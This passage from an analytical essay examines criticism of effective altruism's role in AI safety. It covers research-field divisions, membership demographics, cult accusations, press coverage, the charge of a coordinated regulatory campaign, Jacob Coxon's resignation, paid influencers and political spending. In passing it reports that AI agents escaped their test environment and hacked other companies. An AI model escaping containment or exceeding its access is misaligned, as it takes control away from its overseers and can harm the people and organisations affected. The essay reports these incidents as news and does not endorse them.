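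Silva's classification rules partly produced the zero, because they placed studies of social bias in language models under ethics unless the study treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and offers other measures, two of them fairly independent of the rules. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in safety terms, and 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers.

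The separation between safety and ethics research has practical consequences. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and some of the training meant to make models behave well, harm speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss the harm done by its own filter.

Silva attributes the gap to the field's roots in eugenics, but the counts can't establish that. Bias already had its own conferences and specialists when AI safety began to grow, so the fields may have divided up the subjects for ordinary reasons. The data also fit poorly with the idea that a preoccupation with extinction determines what safety researchers publish. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Far more were about how models work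 internally or how to attack them. However, researchers publish much of their work on catastrophe outside conferences, and Silva did not count that work.

### Who belongs to the movement

The charge of elitism is aimed at the people who worry about extinction from AI rather than at their ideas. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), critics in AI ethics think that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI'" unless everyone else does first. A well-paid engineer, for example, has little reason to fear that an algorithm will deny her housing, but her money would not protect her from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

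Effective altruists are demographically unrepresentative. Of 2,166 respondents to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 71% were male, 76% were white and 82% were 34 or younger. In the 2019 survey, 87% identified as white, but the 2020 report describes the racial mix as similar to the year before, so most of the difference probably comes from how the surveys counted answers. More than 90% of the 2019 respondents had a degree or were studying for one, and 20% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 20 universities. Men still outnumbered women by about two to one in 2024.

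A few billionaires supply most of the movement's money, while most members have ordinary careers. In 2020, about as many non-student members worked in business as in charities, and fewer worked in government or in think tanks and advocacy. These surveys cover people in the EA community who volunteered to respond, and people in AI safety with no tie to that community may differ.

A narrow membership could distort judgements of risk. People notice dangers that they or their friends have experienced, so a group with few Black members may be slow to think of wrongful arrests. People who owe their careers to their intelligence may overestimate what a more intelligent machine could do, and underestimate obstacles such as factories, laws and uncooperative officials. If thirty forecasters studied the same subjects and read the same books, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among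 thirty people who reached the same view separately.

Effective altruists rarely catch malaria, but they have spent large sums preventing it in children they will never meet. They can evidently care about harms they don't experience, at least when someone has measured them, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. They may more easily overlook harms that are difficult to count, such as humiliation by a welfare office's software.

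Outsiders would help with this problem. They would also bring other views on how much risk to accept, which, as Cremer and Kemp argued, is partly a moral question.

### Whether effective altruism is a cult

Many scholars of religion use the term "new religious movement" instead of "cult", because calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has studied it. Those who do use "cult" usually look for a leader whom members may not contradict, control over members' money and daily lives, and serious consequences for leaving, not just strange beliefs and enthusiasm.

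Critics direct these charges at different groups. According to eNCA, the *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult". Torres calls it "a dangerous cult". d'Ancona (2026) applies the word to a company in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the rationalist community of fostering "abusive experiments", race science and a fondness for autocracy.

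Effective altruism does not closely fit the image of a cult with a single leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP, the news agency behind eNCA's report, that having no leader is good, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told." The rationalists fit the image better, since Yudkowsky's writings brought many of them together. Duncan refers to Yudkowsky's "apostles" and "faithful", though he also includes a chapter on dissent among them.

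Evidence of control is more mixed. Several of Anthropic's founders lived together in San Francisco, as many young people in expensive cities do. Shared houses become a problem when the same few people are also each other's employers, partners and funders. A junior researcher may want to report a senior colleague who is friends with her landlord and with the person judging her next grant. She then has good reason to keep quiet, even if nobody threatens her.

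Duncan's allegations of abuse deserve investigation, but they concern rationalists and are little evidence about a Giving What We Can group in another country. Misconduct also doesn't prove that a group is a cult, because churches, universities and companies have sheltered abusers too.

In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), a former Anthropic employee recalls an interviewer asking whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on his answer. An employer who asks this puts real pressure on applicants, but the money would go to charity, whereas cult leaders usually want it for themselves.

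Leaving the movement seems easy for most effective altruists. They don't need permission, and many kept their jobs and friends when they dropped the label after FTX collapsed. It may be harder for a researcher whose salary, housing and social life all depend on the community. Torres, who left and became one of the movement's fiercest critics, has received death threats. Brennan condemns the threats and says that no thinker in these movements, major or minor, supports harassment.

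Gebru and Torres compare the whole bundle of beliefs to a religion because it includes promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse. But people can examine the evidence for a predicted disaster, and those who warned of nuclear war were not a cult. A better test is whether members may say the prediction is wrong, and effective altruists argue about it constantly and in public. The movement as a whole is therefore not a cult in the scholars' sense, though a small household or workplace with one dominant figure could still become one.

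### The movement in the press

Much of the commentary in autumn 2026 presents effective altruists as rich, odd and pleased with themselves. The *Daily Caller* wrote of "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and officials have attacked the movement in similar terms. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. *Fortune* illustrated Scharpf's essay with a photograph of FTX's Bankman-Fried, and *Jacobin* illustrated its article on the movement's self-funding with one of his former colleague Caroline Ellison leaving court. According to the caption, Manifund recently hired Ellison, a convicted fraudster, despite considerable uproar.

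Two essays from 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, mix argument with mockery that gives no reason to think the movement wrong. Stock, a philosopher, asks what "John Stuart Millionaire" will do next and imagines new billionaires bathing in ethically sourced ass's milk. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that Wall Street is enriching "some very weird people".

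Stock argues that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what suits them also serves the general good. Someone who enjoys luxury can say that a mansion will attract other rich donors, and nobody can prove otherwise. The risk is real, and it is greatest when people decide case by case. A public promise to give away a fixed share, such as Giving What We Can's pledge or the Anthropic founders' promise to give 80%, makes such excuses harder. Even so, the founders would keep about $4 billion each on average at the offer price, enough to live in luxury.

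Shultz accuses effective altruists of hubris. He says they think they know better than everyone else where their money should go, and then fund their favourite causes like any other rich people. But all donors choose causes, and effective altruists at least publish reasons that others can challenge. The charge is more convincing when a donor's choice affects people who had no say in it, as spending on AI may.

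Shultz also objects to putting numbers on human lives. In 2010 Dario Amodei was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, though he later changed his mind. Shultz calls this sort of exercise "unbecoming, alienating behavior".

Yet Amodei had to choose somehow, and a donor who refuses to state a ratio still acts on one. He wrote his down, so readers could challenge it. But the exercise didn't include the views of the families, who might have weighed the two deaths differently.

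## The political charge of a coordinated campaign

Officials and investors have accused a few rich effective altruists of paying for and organising public fear of AI in order to get it regulated. This charge could change AI policy, while mocking effective altruists for putting numbers on human lives does little to change it. The Trump administration has pressed the charge hardest. But the first complaints about EA money in Washington, in 2023, were close to the opposite.

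### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023, weeks after the Senate began asking technology executives how to regulate AI, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in government offices and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, majority leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for such staff.

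Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its people in Congress. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, but its main donor had invested in Anthropic, so concern about a conflict of interest had some basis.

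The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, answered that it pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for ideology. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), the institute wanted to supply the government with people who understand technology. Even without screening, people who already fear advanced AI may be more likely to apply. Measuring the fellows' influence would require comparing the bills their offices wrote with those from similar offices that had no fellow.

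Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that the programme placed more than 150 people in its first three years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

EA-linked think tanks were also multiplying. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found several that wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. But Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, said he alone was funding his group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

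### From "regulatory capture" to "Americanism"

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar, replied to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that companies get the rules they want. For example, a large company might support expensive safety tests that its small rivals cannot afford.

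In November Sacks extended the charge to a whole network. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) describes a post in which he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and considers the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

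In March 2026 Sacks promoted an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel about Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Schachtel claimed that people with strong links to effective altruism had set up the group to lure conservatives. *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Elon Musk, whose company develops advanced AI, shared Sacks's post and called the article "troubling".

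The attacks of September 2026 followed a week of unusual alarm about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days Amodei, Altman and Musk called for ways to slow AI development. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

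The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, no longer AI czar but still an adviser, repeated his charge about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

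A week later Curi and Caputo published details of a memo circulating in the White House. Its author, a Trump political adviser from outside the White House, wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not directly connect Amodei with them. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company also criticized the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

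Five days before the midterm elections, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, ran what it called an investigation, Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026). Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

### Four accusations in one

The charge of a coordinated campaign combines four accusations, and proof of one does not prove the others.

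| Accusation | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Funded advocacy | Someone pays people to argue for a policy | Grants, salaries or contracts |
| Coordination | Groups agree on what to say or do, and when | Messages, meetings or plans from before the event |
| Concealment | People hide who is paying or organising from an audience that would want to know | A false statement or a misleading omission by someone who knew the facts |
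| Manufactured opinion | The public holds a view only because of the campaign, or the campaign fakes public support | A comparison with people the campaign did not reach, or proof of fake accounts or signatures |

Nobody seriously disputes that EA donors fund advocacy. But Sacks treated Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure as a propaganda budget, when it covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk and so includes technical research that few voters will hear about.

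Some coordination is also certain, because the organisers announced it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. A week later 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. The letter named two nonprofits that helped organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

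Wang tries to show a hidden plan by tracing these groups' connections. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund closed in 2022, before Hedley arrived. The other leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group Anthropic finances. Wang also points out that Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in response to the escape two days after the disclosure, and that Anthropic is his second-largest campaign contributor.

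These facts make it likely that the organisers knew one another and shared a view of AI. They don't show that the organisers planned the campaign before 21 July. The companies chose when to disclose the escape, and politicians often respond quickly to alarming news.

The same standard weakens the countercharge that the backlash against AI safety is coordinated. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, AI investors and industry-funded political groups. But Johnston selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, and thousands of people can post about a resignation in the news at the same time without planning to. He also found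 many attacks from people with no known ties to the industry.

Concealment has to be judged case by case. Defenders say that the money is public, and Wang's sources support them, since he relied on election filings, forum accounts and the funders and supporters that organisations list on their websites. But Coefficient Giving has yet to publish some of its largest grants, and a grant database doesn't help a lobbyist who meets a Senate aide without knowing who pays the aide's salary. Horizon could fix the second problem by asking each fellow to mention the funding in their email signature.

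Humans First is a harder case. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asks whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter who now represents the group, is the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists launched. If Kremer knew where the group came from, nobody deceived her. Ordinary members could still object if the founders hid their role because they expected conservatives to stay away otherwise. Proving that would require evidence of who founded and funded the group and what it told the people who joined.

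The claim that donors manufactured public opinion has the least support. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI would bring more benefits than harms. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index gives the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. American campaign money is unlikely to explain distrust in the Netherlands. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

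The movement has still had some influence on what people fear. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an EA conference in October, told AFP that without these "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously today, according to eNCA. He meant it as praise, but Sacks could quote it as evidence of a coordinated campaign. Brandes probably exaggerates, because the agents that escaped in July would have frightened people no matter who had warned about them first.

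### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon trained models at OpenAI for three years before moving to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. According to Johnston, Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by late September, and a polling firm's results suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options.

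*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) disputes the story of Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. Ben Goertzel, who has long tried to build AGI, writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that has reportedly taken EA money. According to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2022. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He also notes that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to join AI companies and change them from within.

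None of this shows that anyone paid Coxon to resign. A scholarship from four years earlier is a poor explanation for giving up stock in one of the world's most valuable companies, and even Goertzel thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. But the history does affect how strong his resignation is as evidence that the models are frightening. It is weaker evidence if he was already frightened when he arrived than if he had no opinion about AI risk and became frightened after three years of building models, though even then he may have learned things that outsiders don't know.

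Coordination is more plausible. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. One source says the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But Soares gives many interviews, so the timing alone is weak evidence of coordination.

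The accusation of concealment depends on when DEY. began helping Coxon. If Coxon wrote his thread alone and accepted help only once reporters started calling, his denial may have been true when he made it. If DEY. helped plan the resignation, Coxon misled the public. Settling this would take evidence such as a contract or dated emails, rather than the recollections of anonymous sources.

Even if the announcement was planned, that would not make Coxon's warning false. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A public relations firm can bring a resignation to the attention of millions, but it could hardly have arranged for a senior Anthropic employee to agree with Coxon.

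### Paid messengers

Advocates also pay people who already have an audience. The Future of Life Institute openly advertises a fund, the Digital Media Accelerator, for creators who make videos and other content about AI. But viewers are unlikely to look up a video's maker on a foundation's website, so they need to hear in the video itself who paid for it and whether the funder approved the script.

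American rules don't guarantee that creators will disclose who paid them. The Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose payment when they promote a product, but a video about extinction or a proposed law may not promote one. The Federal Election Commission has not required influencers to label political posts that a campaign paid for. Disclosure therefore depends largely on the funder's contract and the creator's own judgment.

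Supporters of the AI industry use the same method. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes payments to creators who present Chinese AI as a threat. "Dark money" is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future is the industry's main super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One of its representatives defended the campaign by saying "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation. Both sides could answer the complaint by naming the funder in every paid video.

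A paid creator may believe everything she says and may have agreed with the funder for years. Payment still affects what viewers see, because it lets her make ten videos on a subject instead of one. If the sponsor is undisclosed, one organisation's campaign can look like ten people independently reaching the same conclusion.

### Political spending on both sides

People who compare the two sides' spending often use figures that cover different things.

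| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Contributions and commitments, of which $51 million was available to spend in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Its February 2026 gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $135 million | Political donations on all issues, all to Democrats |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $69 million | Federal lobbying on all issues in 2022 |

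Leading the Future's donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has raised seven times as much as Anthropic gave, so the industry had a clear lead in money raised specifically for elections about AI. Anthropic's gift is only partly "EA money", since it comes from an AI company whose leaders deny belonging to the movement. EA donors spend far more on AI safety as a whole than Leading the Future does on elections, but most of their money pays for research, training and organisations.

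Moskovitz's figure comes from the Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a conservative report that doesn't separate his AI-related gifts from his other gifts. Donors have promised but not yet given about $38 billion of the $43 billion in its title, and they haven't chosen what most of that money will fund. The report also puts the network's combined political giving at more than $611 million, but its list of funders includes Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, rich Democrats whose ties to effective altruism are much weaker than Moskovitz's. This broad definition makes the network look larger and more partisan.

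EA-linked groups have affected legislation even without an advantage in election spending. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* says nonprofits with ties to the movement championed some of the AI safeguards that states have discussed or passed. Sacks was therefore right that such groups helped bring about state regulation. But this is ordinary lobbying, and it doesn't show that voters were tricked into wanting the laws.

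Political spending can also backfire. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was far from the front of the race until the attack boosted his campaign.

Something similar may have happened to the administration. Nolan and Forlini describe its attacks as an attempt to discredit fear of AI before it leads to laws, and report that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. Calling the movement strange is easier than explaining why agents that hack other companies are not a concern. Congress would have to decide what to do about those agents even if every effective altruist gave up politics.

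Calling the attacks a distraction is only a partial reply, and an advocate who calls every question about funding a smear is also avoiding the subject. Voters may reasonably want to know who is paying for an AI campaign and who is paying for the opposition.

### Changing names or speaking openly

Several organisations have changed names that critics associate with the movement. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the same month as Sacks's post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The foundation said it changed its name because it increasingly works with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. A coefficient multiplies a quantity, and the foundation wants to multiply the good those donors do. This explanation is credible because such donors already supply a good part of its money, and an organisation that large could hardly have chosen a new name within days of a hostile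 post.

The Transformative AI Fund has a more precise name than the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers partly attributed its closure to institutional friction. Dropping "long-term" also removed a reminder of longtermism, an unpopular idea. But neither of the old names contained the words "effective altruism", so the changes are weak evidence that anyone was trying to avoid the label.

Individuals who drop the label take a bigger risk. Daniel Colson, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in 2023, tried to distance himself from effective altruism after FTX collapsed. Matsakis found a 2016 biography describing him as co-director of a project to start EA groups at every college. Colson may have changed his mind in those seven years, but readers who learn of the connection from a journalist may wonder what else he has left out.

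Other effective altruists have defended the movement by name. In October, Singer answered the Department of War by pointing to the $1.4 billion that donors have given to charities on GiveWell's advice, which he contrasted with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. This is a strong reply to the memo's line about shrimp and families, but it does little to answer Sacks, who objects to the influence of the donors' other money in Washington. Robinson told AFP that he sees the scrutiny as a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now".

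Speaking openly about ties to effective altruism has drawbacks for people who work on policy. A Republican senator may refuse to meet an effective altruist but listen to the same proposal from an expert on computer security. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey of the movement that Nolan and Forlini cite, so the label also suggests a party allegiance that the expert may not have. Many people in AI safety have never belonged to the movement, so the label would be inaccurate for them.

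The argument for openness is strongest when someone has a tie that listeners would consider relevant. The security expert doesn't need to introduce herself as an effective altruist just because she once read a book by MacAskill, but if Coefficient Giving pays her salary, she should say so before the senator asks. She may lose some meetings, but an opponent who finds the funding later won't be able to present it as a secret.
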